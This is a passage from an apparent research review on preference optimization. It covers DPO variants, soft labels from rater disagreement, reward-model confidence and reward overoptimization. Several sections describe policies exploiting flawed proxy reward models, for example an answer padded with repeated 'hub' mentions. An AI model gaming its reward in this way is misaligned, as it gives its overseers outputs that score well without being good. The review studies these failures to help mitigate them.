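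In simulations where the researchers knew the true probabilities, smoothing by the share of dissent predicted new preferences better than training without smoothing. The researchers then trained language models with 7 billion and 15 billion parameters, and the new method's answers beat DPO's in comparisons by two AI judges. On the smaller model, the new method also beat DPO with uniform smoothing at three settings, which is the most direct comparison of uniform and pair-specific smoothing. The language-model tests measured only win rates, so they don't show whether the models' confidence matched the actual split among any group of raters.

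*DPO-PRO* allows for error in the estimated split by training against an unfavorable version of it. For example, if the true share could be anywhere from 65% to 85%, the safest prediction is 65%. The method is equivalent to DPO with a penalty for overconfidence where the preference signal is weak. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that DPO-PRO handled noisy preferences better than existing versions of DPO, both on standard benchmarks and on a public-health task of designing reward functions.

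*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) multiplies the gap by a factor that depends on the soft label $\hat{p}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{geo}} = -\log\sigma\big((2\hat{p}-1)\,d\big)$$

The factor is 1 for a unanimous pair, 0.5 for a three-to-one split and 0 for an even split, so the policy learns nothing from evenly split pairs. On any other pair, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so geometric averaging slows learning on contested pairs but sets no finite limit on confidence. A long enough training run could still make the policy overconfident about the necklace.

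### What happened on Plasma Plan

The researchers behind geometric averaging tested it on Plasma Plan, a set of plans for everyday goals such as going to see a movie. They trained a small language model on about 60,000 pairs, each with one plan by a person and one by PaLM 2-L, a larger model. PaLM 2-L also supplied the soft labels, many of them between 70% and 90%, and judged the finished policies' plans against its own. The table gives win rates on 861 test goals:

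| Method | No flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 83.2% | 83.0% | 81.5% | 79.6% |
| Conservative DPO | 76.0% | 73.4% | 71.7% | 70.6% |
| Geometric averaging | 85.5% | 84.3% | 82.8% | 81.1% |

Conservative DPO and geometric averaging used the same soft labels in this experiment, a separate one for each pair, so their different results do not show that uniform softening fails and pair-specific softening succeeds. At equal $\beta$, the two losses have the same slope at the start of training, proportional to $\hat{p} - 0.5$. They diverge later because conservative DPO stops when its prediction reaches the soft label, while geometric averaging continues.

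The two methods also used different values of $\beta$. Geometric averaging used 0.3, its best value in a sweep, while conservative DPO used 0.1, which suited ordinary DPO. With these values, the geometric loss has a steeper slope at the start of training than the ordinary DPO loss on every pair with a soft label above two thirds. Much of geometric averaging's advantage may therefore come from learning more from fairly clear pairs, rather than from caution about contested ones.

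The experiment also compared accidental and deliberate softening directly. In one version, the researchers randomly flipped some of the soft labels, and in another they replaced every soft label with its average over the possible flips. The averaged labels did better in five of six comparisons, but never by more than 1.3 percentage points. With one training run per setting, that difference is too small to show that either is better.

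Ordinary DPO with 30% of its labels flipped also did slightly better than conservative DPO with none flipped (79.6% against 76.0%). If the flips had acted fully as smoothing, they would have capped predictions at 70%, lower than many of conservative DPO's targets. The policy may have partly memorized the flipped labels, so that they restrained it less than the average loss implies.

DPO lost only 3.6 points as the flip rate rose from zero to 30%, but it was much more sensitive in other experiments. *ROPO* (2024) cites a finding that a 10% increase in the noise rate could reduce DPO's win rate by 30%.

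### Separating ambiguous pairs from wrong labels

Pairs that raters disagree on need different treatment from pairs that are mislabeled. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li analyze mislabeling and uncertainty as separate kinds of noise and describe how performance on new examples decays under each. Cho and colleagues propose PLC-DPO, a method that tries to tell the two apart during training.

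The method measures the gap by which the current policy favors the recorded winner and compares it with a running average over other pairs. A gap far above average suggests that the label is right, one far below suggests that it is reversed, and one near the average suggests a tie. Each pair gets a weight for each possibility. These weights determine how much training reinforces the label, reverses it, or pushes the gap toward zero. Training begins with ordinary DPO, because the gaps carry little information at first.

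Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and test set, PLC-DPO won 60.5% of the time against ordinary DPO trained on the same data. The gain was larger when the labels were worse. On two relatively clean datasets, PLC-DPO won 50.0% and 50.9% of the time, but after the researchers flipped 30% of the labels, it won 72.3% and 69.5%.

Most of the benefit seems to come from reversing labels. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the full method had an average win rate of 59.0% against DPO. The average fell to 57.6% without the tie option and to 51.6% without the reversal option. Ties mattered more when they were more common in the data. When the researchers replaced 30% of the pairs with pairs of equally rated answers, the method's win rate over DPO rose from 58.3% to 68.5%.

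PLC-DPO was not good at finding contested pairs, though. On MultiPref, its average tie weight rose only from 0.081 when raters were unanimous to 0.090 when they diverged and 0.100 when most called a tie. The method could also treat a minority preference as an error. If the policy has learned to favor short answers, a sincere vote for the long necklace answer looks like a reversed label, and training on its reverse would count that vote as support for the majority.

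Correcting labels can also increase error when the labels are already right. In a simulation in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), PLC-DPO had an error of 0.250 on clean labels, compared with 0.162 for ordinary DPO. When some labels were wrong, PLC-DPO had the lower error, 0.222 against 0.364. Results also vary between research groups. *RE-PO*, which weights each label by its estimated chance of being correct, reports gains of up to 7.0% on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark. In Cho and colleagues' tests, the same method beat DPO only 49.2% of the time.

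If accidental errors improved models by curbing their overconfidence, uniform smoothing should improve them too, since it has the same average target. It did in the movie-review test with a separate reward model, but generally not in DPO. It remains plausible that softening helps only on pairs where people really disagree. Honest disagreement falls on those pairs by definition, while random errors mostly soften pairs on which raters would have been unanimous.

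One result fits the narrower version. In the geometric-averaging experiments, conservative DPO beat ordinary DPO when a single model was trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data, which sometimes reward opposite behavior. The scores were 72.7% to 71.6% on helpfulness and 72.4% to 70.3% on harmlessness. These differences are slight, and the conflict was between two sets of labels rather than between raters judging the same pair.

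### Better predictions, worse answers

Win rates are a poor measure of confidence, and only a few of these experiments measured anything else. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* also tested how well the trained policies predicted which of two plans the AI judge would prefer. DPO was right on 94.0% of pairs like those in its training data, but on only 61.6% of pairs that included a plan by GPT-4 and 66.3% of those with one by GPT-3.5. Conservative DPO had the best average accuracy, even though it wrote worse plans. DPO also sharply widened the gap between winning and losing answers, while conservative DPO widened it less.

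The way the researchers generated answers may explain why better predictions didn't produce better plans. Like Cho and colleagues, they had each policy choose the most likely token at every step. The policy then produces the same token whether it gives that token a probability of 60% or 99.9%. A policy that had collapsed onto one style of answer would not be penalized in these tests as long as the judge liked that style.

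## What do models learn from unanimous and from contested comparisons?

Training reward models on labels that record disagreement makes them less confident about nearly everything, including pairs on which people agree. They learn very little about which pairs are contested. In two experiments, reward models trained on labels with little or no disagreement led to worse policies, though neither experiment shows that overconfidence was the reason.

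### An early test on summaries

Gooding and Mansoor reused the summarization data from Stiennon and colleagues. They kept comparisons that more than one rater had judged and built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each. One set had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one had a spread of agreement levels like that of the original data, and one was a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested all four models on 1,267 other randomly chosen comparisons.

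The set with a spread of agreement levels gave the most accurate reward model, and the lowest-agreement set gave clearly the least accurate. The latter is unsurprising, because when raters split evenly, a label for either side contains almost no information about quality.

The researchers then compared each reward model's scores with experts' ratings of a separate collection of news summaries. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated:

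| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Spread | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Finally, they used each reward model to train a small summarizer and scored its summaries with ROUGE, which measures overlap with a human-written summary. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 shared pairs of neighboring words, and ROUGE-L measures the length of the longest shared sequence of words. The spread gave the best summaries on all three measures before overfitting set in, and the lowest-agreement set gave the worst. The highest-agreement reward model was fairly accurate, but training against it didn't raise ROUGE-2 or ROUGE-L.

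Gooding and Mansoor's explanation is that people agree when one summary is obviously worse, so unanimous pairs train a reward model to detect obvious faults. A reward model that mainly detects garbled summaries is of little use for training a summarizer that already writes clearly. The correlations only partly support this explanation. The highest-agreement model was weaker than the spread model on coherence and relevance, but it was the best of the four on factual consistency, which is not a superficial quality. Gooding and Mansoor give factual correctness as an example of where human labels are most useful.

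The differences may also be partly noise. The researchers acknowledge that the random set had nearly the same mix of agreement levels as the spread, yet their correlations with factual consistency were 0.69 and 0.35. If two similar training sets can differ that much, it is risky to attribute the other differences in the table to agreement alone.

Another possible explanation is that dissenting labels act as regularization by limiting how far the score gap between two summaries can widen. Unanimous pairs have no dissenting labels, so the highest-agreement model may have been overconfident. Its accuracy wouldn't show this, because accuracy depends only on which summary scores higher, not by how much, but the summarizer would have been trained on exaggerated rewards.

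We can't tell from this experiment whether that happened, because Gooding and Mansoor didn't measure the reward models' confidence. They also don't make clear whether they trained on the majority's label or one rater's when a comparison had several votes. If they used majority labels, a contested pair would have had the same kind of label as a unanimous one. The regularization account also has trouble explaining the lowest-agreement set, which should have restrained the reward model most but produced the worst summaries. At best, some disagreement helps when the labels still contain enough information about quality.

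A follow-up experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by dividing the highest-agreement model's scores by a constant before training the summarizer. If this fixed the problem, overconfidence was the cause. If it made no difference, the reward model had learned the wrong things.

### Training on every rater's label

Zhang and colleagues did measure confidence. They trained Bradley–Terry reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 in two ways, once with the majority label for each pair and once with every rater's label as a separate training example. They then took 500 new pairs from each dataset and recorded the probability that the model gave to whichever answer it favored. The table shows the averages:

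| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters agreed on a winner | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Raters disagreed | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Most raters called a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |

Keeping the dissenting labels lowered confidence in every row, consistent with the first part of the claim. But on MultiPref, it lowered confidence by about the same amount whether raters agreed or not. Converted to log-odds, the average prediction fell from 1.30 to 0.70 on pairs where they agreed and from 1.37 to 0.68 on pairs where they didn't. Halving all the scores would have had nearly the same effect, and a developer could undo most of the reduction by retuning $\beta$.

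The lower confidence was more realistic on average. On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels matched individual raters' choices 66.3% of the time, but its confidence was about 80% on pairs where raters had a preference. The model trained on all labels matched their choices 64.8% of the time, close to its confidence of 66% to 67%. This comparison is rough because the accuracy figures cover the whole test set, but it suggests that majority voting caused overconfidence and that the extra labels removed most of it.

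The models could partly detect that two answers were about equally good, but not that the answers would divide people. Their confidence was 8 to 14 points lower on MultiPref pairs that most raters called a tie than on pairs where raters disagreed. Larger models were worse at recognizing ties. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a leading reward model at the time, averaged 84% confidence on pairs where raters agreed and 76% on ties.

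One reason may be that three to five votes per pair are too few to show reliably which pairs are contested, as in Kohli's experiments with sentence pairs. Another may be that Zhang and colleagues excluded pairs on which raters had only slight preferences, so the remaining contested pairs probably differ in obvious ways, like the long and short necklace answers. If a reward model has learned to score answers partly by length, it will give two such answers very different scores even though people disagree about which length is better.

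*No Preference Left Behind* (2024) studied policies instead of reward models, using DPO on data that contains both labels for the same pair. The policy's margin in favor of the majority's choice grew during training, while the margin for the minority's choice stayed negative and kept falling. For a single pair, the two margins are the same number with opposite signs, so one has to fall when the other rises, though the paper takes the fall as a sign that DPO fails minorities. Overconfidence depends on where the margins stop. With a three-to-one vote, the DPO loss is lowest at margins of 1.10 and −1.10.

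### Rewards as distributions

A Bradley–Terry reward model gives each answer a single score, so it can't distinguish two recipes that nobody cares about from two that people love or hate. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each answer, with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$.

The model treats each rater's opinion as a random draw from the distribution of the difference between the two scores. A difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong preference. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations until the predicted share of each label matches its share among the raters.

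Suppose the average difference favors the first answer by 0.5. If the standard deviation of the difference is also 0.5, the model predicts that 50% of raters prefer the first answer, 48% call a tie and 2% prefer the second. If the standard deviation is 3, the model still predicts that 50% prefer the first answer, but only 13% call a tie and 37% prefer the second. Because the average is the same in both cases, only the spread shows that the second case is contested.

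To find contested pairs, the researchers calculated

$$|\mu_A-\mu_B| - \lambda(\sigma_A+\sigma_B)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the spread counts. A low value marks a pair as probably contested. For ordinary reward models, they treated a small score gap as the sign of disagreement. They judged each method by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen contested pair as more contested than a randomly chosen agreed one. Guessing gives 0.5.

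| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and spread | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Distribution over 1–5 scores | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The best distributional model improved AUROC by about 0.16 on each dataset, and the mean-and-spread model did so without losing accuracy. An earlier mean-and-spread model by Siththaranjan and colleagues, which did not account for ties or the strength of preferences, had AUROCs of only 0.549 and 0.573 and much lower accuracy.

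An AUROC of 0.615 is still far from reliable, since the model puts a contested pair and an agreed pair in the wrong order nearly two times in five. But the ordinary models scored below 0.5, so the labels contained some information about disagreement that those models failed to use. Zhang and colleagues also used the score-distribution model to rank the prompts in WildBench, a set of real user requests, by how divisive their answers were. Among the top 50, they found 21 prompts that some models complied with and others refused, and 8 that were ambiguous.

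### Vote shares against majority labels

In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) repeated this comparison with a 3-billion-parameter reward model, training it on either a hard majority label for each pair or a soft label equal to the share of votes. As in the earlier experiment, vote shares gave smaller score gaps. They then trained policies against the resulting reward models.

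They tested the models on two benchmarks. RewardBench mostly contains pairs in which one answer is clearly better, while PPE-P draws on votes by chatbot users, who often disagree. Lower Brier scores are better:

| Training data | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench Brier | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, vote shares | 71.7% | 0.209 | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| MultiPref, majority labels | 75.9% | 0.194 | 57.1% | 0.295 |
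| HelpSteer3, vote shares | 79.4% | 0.169 | 60.9% | 0.267 |
| HelpSteer3, majority labels | 77.7% | 0.178 | 60.3% | 0.285 |

Predicting 50% for every pair would give a Brier score of 0.25. On PPE-P, the MultiPref model trained on majority labels scored worse than that, and the one trained on vote shares scored slightly better. On RewardBench, the majority-label model scored better than the vote-share model, presumably because confidence is an advantage when most pairs have a clear winner. With HelpSteer3, the vote-share model did better on both benchmarks, though both models did worse than a constant 50% on PPE-P.

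Fang and colleagues then used the MultiPref reward models to train a 1-billion-parameter policy, with a larger reward model standing in for the true standard. When the reward models were only used to pick the best of several answers, those trained on majority labels and those trained on vote shares performed about equally well. Under reinforcement learning, which optimizes a policy much more strongly, the policy trained against majority labels quickly got worse by the true standard, which they attribute to reward hacking. The policy trained against vote shares held up better.

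This experiment connects all three parts of the claim. Discarding disagreement widened the score gaps, and the resulting policy exploited its reward model sooner. But if both runs used the same $\beta$, the smaller gaps in the run that kept disagreement would alone have had the effect of a stronger KL penalty. Raising $\beta$ might have protected the majority-label policy just as well. The policy was also very small, and another model supplied the standard for true quality.

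A further result makes overconfidence a more plausible cause. Fang and colleagues also trained a mean-and-spread reward model on vote shares, and its policy degraded quickly too. For this model, the votes determine only the ratio

$$\frac{r_A-r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}$$

where $r$ is an answer's mean score and $s$ is its standard deviation. A 75% vote share requires a ratio of about 0.67, but a gap of 0.67 with a combined spread of 1 satisfies this just as well as a gap of 67 with a spread of 100. If developers then train the policy on the mean scores alone, the split vote no longer limits the reward. Disagreement was in the labels, but the model could absorb it in the spread and leave the score gap as wide as before.

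Fang and colleagues fix the scale with extra labels that record whether each answer passes a low and a high standard of quality. Policies trained with these labels stayed stable. Because the labels came from other reward models and AI judges, some of the benefit may come from the added information about quality. The researchers also found that subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from each score helped when picking the best of several answers.

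Other experiments have found no benefit from preserving disagreement, but most of them measured only accuracy. *ResponseRank* trained Bradley–Terry models on MultiPref with two kinds of soft label, one based on the average opinion and one on how strongly raters agreed. Neither led to higher accuracy on RewardBench than ordinary training.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, describes the most direct recent test of unanimous data. Three raters judged which answer in each pair was more engaging. The developers then trained separate reward models on only the unanimous pairs, on all the labels including conflicting ones, and on one random label per pair. On unanimous test pairs, models that score each answer separately were right 70.9%, 70.6% and 71.0% of the time, respectively, compared with 66.8% before this training. A second type, which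 processes both answers together, reached 72.9%, 72.1% and 72.5%.

Leaving out contested pairs thus barely improved accuracy. When the developers tested the first type of model against one randomly chosen rater per pair, it scored 59.0% before training and between 58.9% and 60.2% after. Training appeared to make little difference because those labels were too noisy to show the improvement. The developers caution that engagement is subjective and that factual tasks may need stricter agreement. They didn't report the models' confidence, which the unanimous data should have affected if the claim is right.

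### The dispute over difficult pairs

Other studies sort pairs by how difficult they are for a model. They may bear on the same question, since contested pairs seem likely to be difficult, but their two main results contradict each other.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, found that difficult pairs make DPO worse. They split a dataset in half, trained a policy on one half and calculated its DPO loss on each pair in the other half. They repeated this with three random splits, so that each pair had three losses from policies that weren't trained on it, and counted a pair as difficult if its average loss was high. They then trained a new policy on only the easier half of the data, starting with the easiest pairs.

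The table shows how often an AI judge preferred each policy's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo:

| Training method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 12.5% | 15.5% |
| DPO with label smoothing | 12.7% | 14.8% |
| DPO with suspect labels flipped | 13.1% | 15.9% |
| DPO on the easier half | 28.9% | 25.3% |

Part of the improvement came from longer answers, which the judge tends to favor. On a version of the test that adjusts for length, the win rate still rose from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama. The researchers took the figures for ordinary DPO from an earlier paper, but leaving out the difficult pairs also improved results in their own runs with four models and two datasets.

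The policy trained on easier pairs performed better and was also more confident. It assigned its own answers a higher probability and separated winners from losers in new pairs by a wider margin. One would expect the opposite if difficult pairs were usefully restraining the policy. But Mistral's score on a set of school math problems fell from 30.4% with ordinary DPO to 14.5%. Gao and colleagues attribute this partly to the format of its answers and partly to the missing math pairs. Keeping 60% of the data raised the score to 28.6%.

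Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, did the reverse and kept only the most difficult 10% of pairs. They reported that training on these pairs often worked as well as training on the full dataset, or better. They measure difficulty by the gap between the winner's and loser's log-ratios under a policy that someone else has already trained with DPO, and count pairs with smaller gaps as more difficult. They argue that small gaps give larger training steps, so the model learns more from each example.

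An 8-billion-parameter policy had a length-adjusted win rate of 20.6% when trained on the difficult tenth of the Skywork dataset and 18.1% when trained on all of it. On the other three datasets, using only the difficult tenth made between almost no difference and a 1.1-point improvement. But reward models had higher overall accuracy when trained on the full dataset in three of the four cases, and with Skywork, their accuracy on reasoning fell from 83.5% with the full dataset to 61.4% with the difficult tenth.

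The two definitions of difficulty are almost the same. The DPO loss falls as the gap grows, so for any one policy, the pairs with the highest loss are those with the smallest gap. One method therefore discards the pairs that the other keeps.

Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. Gao and colleagues used earlier versions of the model they wanted to train, so their measure reflects which pairs are hard for that model. They found that larger models can use more of the difficult data, with the best share rising from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for one with 14 billion. Qi and colleagues used an outside policy that had already gone through preference training, and pairs that are difficult for that policy may be manageable for a different model.

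The amount of data differed too. A random tenth of Skywork gave a win rate of 19.6%, which also beat the full dataset, so some of the gain there came from training on less data. When Qi and colleagues tested the rival method, they kept only 10% of the pairs, and it did worse than a random tenth on three of the four datasets. But Gao and colleagues recommend keeping about half, and they report that keeping too few easy pairs hurts performance. Qi and colleagues also describe the rival method as using a reward model's uncertainty, but the procedure Gao and colleagues set out does not use it.

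### Why a difficult pair need not be contested

Neither experiment measured disagreement among people. One of the moderately difficult pairs from Gao and colleagues contains two answers to the sum of 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012, only one of which is correct. People who checked the sum would all choose the same answer, but the pair is hard for a small language model. Another pair involves translation from Japanese to Filipino.

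Wrong labels can also make a pair difficult. One of the pairs with the highest loss came from a request to punctuate a short phrase about a ferry trip. The response labeled better punctuates the phrase and then adds a long, unrequested description of Alaska's coast, while the other only punctuates it. Most people would probably reverse that label. But reversing the labels on the most difficult 40% of pairs didn't help, so Gao and colleagues conclude that wrong labels are not the main problem.

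Qi and colleagues rank pairs by the signed gap, so a pair counts as more difficult when the outside policy strongly favors the recorded loser than when it has no preference. If the policy disagrees with the labels on more than 10% of pairs, the 10% selected as most difficult will all be pairs of this kind. They may be mistakes by the policy, wrong labels or minority opinions, but they are not the evenly balanced cases that the theoretical argument describes.

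Contested pairs can also be easy for a model. A policy that has learned to favor short answers will give the two necklace answers very different scores, however the raters split. Zhang and colleagues' AUROC figures show how general this is, since using a small score gap to find contested pairs worked slightly worse than guessing.

With only one label per pair, whether a contested pair looks difficult depends on whose vote the developers recorded. Suppose a policy correctly predicts that 75% of raters prefer the short answer. Its loss is 0.29 if the recorded label comes from the majority and 1.39 if it comes from a dissenter. Removing high-loss pairs would therefore tend to remove minority votes, making contested questions look unanimous. That could have contributed to the wider margins in Gao and colleagues' policies, but the filter also removed hard arithmetic and wrong labels. Many of the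 labels in both experiments came from AI judges, so there are no human votes to help separate these effects.

Filtering by the raters' votes themselves would be a cleaner test. *RA-DPO* (2026) does this for sexism detection, selecting DPO pairs by how much annotators agree. It compares the selected pairs with random sets of the same size, so the amount of data can't explain the result. The comparisons support an earlier finding, from another stage of training, that subsets chosen by a score rarely improve on random ones.

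## Does label noise reduce reward overoptimization?

In experiments so far, random label flips have generally made reward overoptimization worse. Flips can lower a reward model's confidence, but they also make it misjudge more answers, and strong optimization exploits those mistakes. Most of these experiments flip labels at random, so they are weaker evidence about honest disagreement among raters.

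### The gold-model set-up

Most researchers study overoptimization with the set-up from Gao, Schulman and Hilton, which avoids the cost of human ratings. A large reward model, called the gold model, labels pairs of answers in place of people. Researchers train a smaller proxy reward model on those labels, optimize a policy against the proxy, and score the policy's answers with both models. Usually both scores rise at first. If the gold score then falls while the proxy score keeps rising, the policy is overoptimized.

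The optimization usually takes one of two forms. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, most often with an algorithm called PPO. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy alone. The policy writes $n$ answers to a prompt, the proxy scores them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score. A larger $n$ means stronger optimization, which researchers usually measure as a KL divergence from the reference policy:

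$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Choosing the best of 12,500 answers gives a KL divergence of about 8.4.

### An early test with flipped labels

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) added label noise to this set-up. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and most of their proxies had 44 million. They trained the proxies for five passes over labels for 46,000 prompts, with either every label correct or 25% of them flipped. They chose 25% because raters often disagree about that much. But flipping about 15% of labels is enough to produce 25% disagreement, so they added more noise than they intended.

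The researchers mainly wanted to test ensembles, which are groups of reward models that score each answer together. Each ensemble had five models trained on the same labels with different random seeds. The researchers combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a penalty for how much the scores varied.

With clean labels, all three kinds of ensemble avoided overoptimization in best-of-n sampling. With 25% of labels flipped, the ensemble that simply averaged its models' scores no longer did, but the two more cautious kinds still did. Compared with single reward models, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones, evidently because noise gave the individual models more errors for the ensemble to correct.

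The five models' scores show these errors more directly. The scores varied much more from model to model when the labels were noisy, and the variation grew about 2.5 times as PPO trained a policy against their average. The policy was moving toward answers that the models scored inconsistently. The variation probably understates the errors, because all five models trained on the same flipped labels, and a mistake they all learned wouldn't make their scores differ.

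With noisy labels and a single reward model, PPO needed a KL coefficient of 0.2 to avoid overoptimization, which greatly reduced performance. With the two cautious ensembles, it needed a coefficient of only 0.01, which didn't notably reduce performance. All of these results used noisy labels, so they don't show how large a coefficient a single model would have needed with clean labels.

The KL coefficients that gave the best final gold scores are more informative. If label flips only shrank the score gaps, they would act like a larger $\beta$, and the best coefficient should fall to compensate. Instead, adding noise left it at 0.01 for a single reward model and raised it from 0.01 to 0.1 for the averaged ensemble. The researchers probably tried only a few values, but these results give no sign that noise reduced the need for a KL penalty.

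Coste and colleagues had trouble seeing overoptimization in best-of-n sampling when they repeated the experiments of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, so they added label noise, flipping 25% of the labels, to make it more visible. They note that this agrees with earlier noise experiments by Dubois and colleagues.

One of their sample answers illustrates overoptimization. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, a policy trained with PPO against a single reward model named the right one and then called it a hub about ten times. The reward model had apparently learned to favor long answers regardless of content.

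### Later tests

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* used the same gold model and proxies of the same size, but varied the amount of training data. The researchers trained proxies on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 and 80,000 pairs, with either none or 25% of the labels flipped, and repeated each run with four random seeds. They then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Overoptimization sometimes appeared with clean labels but was more pronounced with noisy ones. It was also more apparent when the proxy had less training data.

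The gold score usually rose and then fell, but in some runs it dropped as soon as best-of-n sampling began, so the best choice was not to use the proxy at all. In some of the noisy runs, the gold score fell or stayed flat as $n$ grew and then rose at large $n$, which the researchers do not explain. With so few seeds and such different curves, the experiment is better evidence for a general tendency than for any estimate of its size.

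A second 2025 experiment used a flip rate closer to what ordinary disagreement implies. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) flipped 15% of the labels used to train a 1.1-billion-parameter proxy. Every algorithm they tested reached a lower gold score than it had with clean labels.

A lower gold score doesn't necessarily mean more exploitation, since the policy also learns less from a proxy with a weaker signal. But if noise were a useful safeguard, at least one algorithm should have done better with it. The researchers ran ordinary PPO without a KL penalty in their main experiments, which makes it a poor test of the theory about score gaps. Without a penalty, shrinking every gap by the same factor doesn't change which policy is best.

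Dai and colleagues also examined where proxies go wrong when their labels are clean. They looked for answers containing words or word fragments that would be very unlikely at that point in the proxy's training data. When a policy's answer had none of these, the proxy and the gold model agreed 75.9% of the time on whether it beat the starting model's answer, compared with 58.1% when it had some. Answers with these unlikely words or fragments became more common as training went on. Softer labels on the original pairs can do little about errors on these unfamiliar answers.

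### Why lower confidence doesn't prevent exploitation

Flipped labels weaken the signal a reward model learns from, but they don't reduce its errors proportionately. Suppose a reward model has to learn whether people like or dislike each of 1,000 features of answers, such as numbered lists, from nine labels per feature. Raters all agree about every feature, so with clean labels the model gets all 1,000 right. If 25% of the labels are flipped, the majority is wrong for about 5% of features, so the model learns the opposite of what people want for about 49 of them.

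The model is also less confident on average, because only about three quarters of the labels for each feature now agree. But the policy gets a higher score for each feature that the model has learned backward, so training pushes the policy toward all 49 of those features.

The same thing happens with whole answers. Suppose a proxy's score is

$$\text{score} = a\,q + e$$

where $q$ is the answer's true quality in standard deviations above average, $a$ is the strength of the signal, and $e$ is an unrelated error with a standard deviation of $\tau$. If quality and error both follow a bell curve, the average quality of the answer that best-of-n sampling picks is

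$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+\tau^2}}\;m_n$$

Here $m_n$ is the average quality of the best of $n$ answers if the scores had no errors, which is about 2.5 for $n = 100$. Halving both $a$ and $\tau$ halves the reward model's confidence but doesn't change which answers it picks, because best-of-n sampling uses only the ranking of the scores.

Label flips change the ranking because they weaken the signal $a$ while leaving the error from having few labels roughly the same. For two answers of similar quality, a flip rate of $\varepsilon$ multiplies $a$ by about $1-2\varepsilon$, so a flip rate of 25% halves it. If $a$ starts at 1 and the error has a standard deviation $\tau$ of 0.5, the average quality of the answer ranked highest out of 100 falls from 2.2 to 1.8 standard deviations above the mean.

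In this model, quality still rises with $n$, only more slowly. For it to fall, the errors must be worse among the highest-scoring answers. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* gives an example in which the proxy scores answers evenly from 0 to 1, and true quality is proportional to $x^{12}(1-x)$ for an answer with a score of $x$. True quality rises until the proxy's score reaches about 0.92 and then drops to zero. If the best possible answer has a quality of 1, the averages are:

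| Answers sampled | Proxy's score for the chosen answer | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 12 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.03 |

Dividing all the proxy's scores by ten would not change the true quality in any row. The researchers compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. Even infrequent errors can matter. If a proxy misjudges only the 5% of answers that it scores highest, its top pick from 50 answers will come from that group 92% of the time.

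Smaller score gaps do help in soft best-of-n sampling, which chooses each of the $n$ answers with a probability proportional to $e^{\lambda \cdot \text{score}}$. Halving every score has the same effect as halving $\lambda$, so sampling favors high-scoring answers less strongly. In the researchers' tests, a well-chosen $\lambda$ reached the same peak gold score as ordinary best-of-n sampling, and the score stayed nearly flat as $n$ grew. A developer can get the same effect by lowering $\lambda$, without adding errors to the ranking. Choosing the right value requires some ratings of true quality, or a trusted substitute such as a stronger reward model.

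### Noisy data works like less data

Im and Li derived how much data is needed to overcome the noise. Their theory covers DPO, IPO and related methods early in training, before the loss has fallen very far. They assume that the model's internal representations of examples cluster around two directions, one for each preferred answer. They measure success by how often the trained model ranks a new pair correctly.

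If the clusters are tight, far apart and backed by enough examples, the error rate stays close to zero until the flip rate gets near 50%. Otherwise, the number of examples needed for a low error rate grows at least as fast as

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2}$$

ignoring slower-growing terms, where $\gamma$ measures how tightly the examples cluster. A flip rate of 15% doubles the requirement, 25% quadruples it and 35% multiplies it by 11. They get almost the same results when labels are uncertain rather than flipped, meaning that the chance of a reversed label is higher when the two answers are closer in quality.

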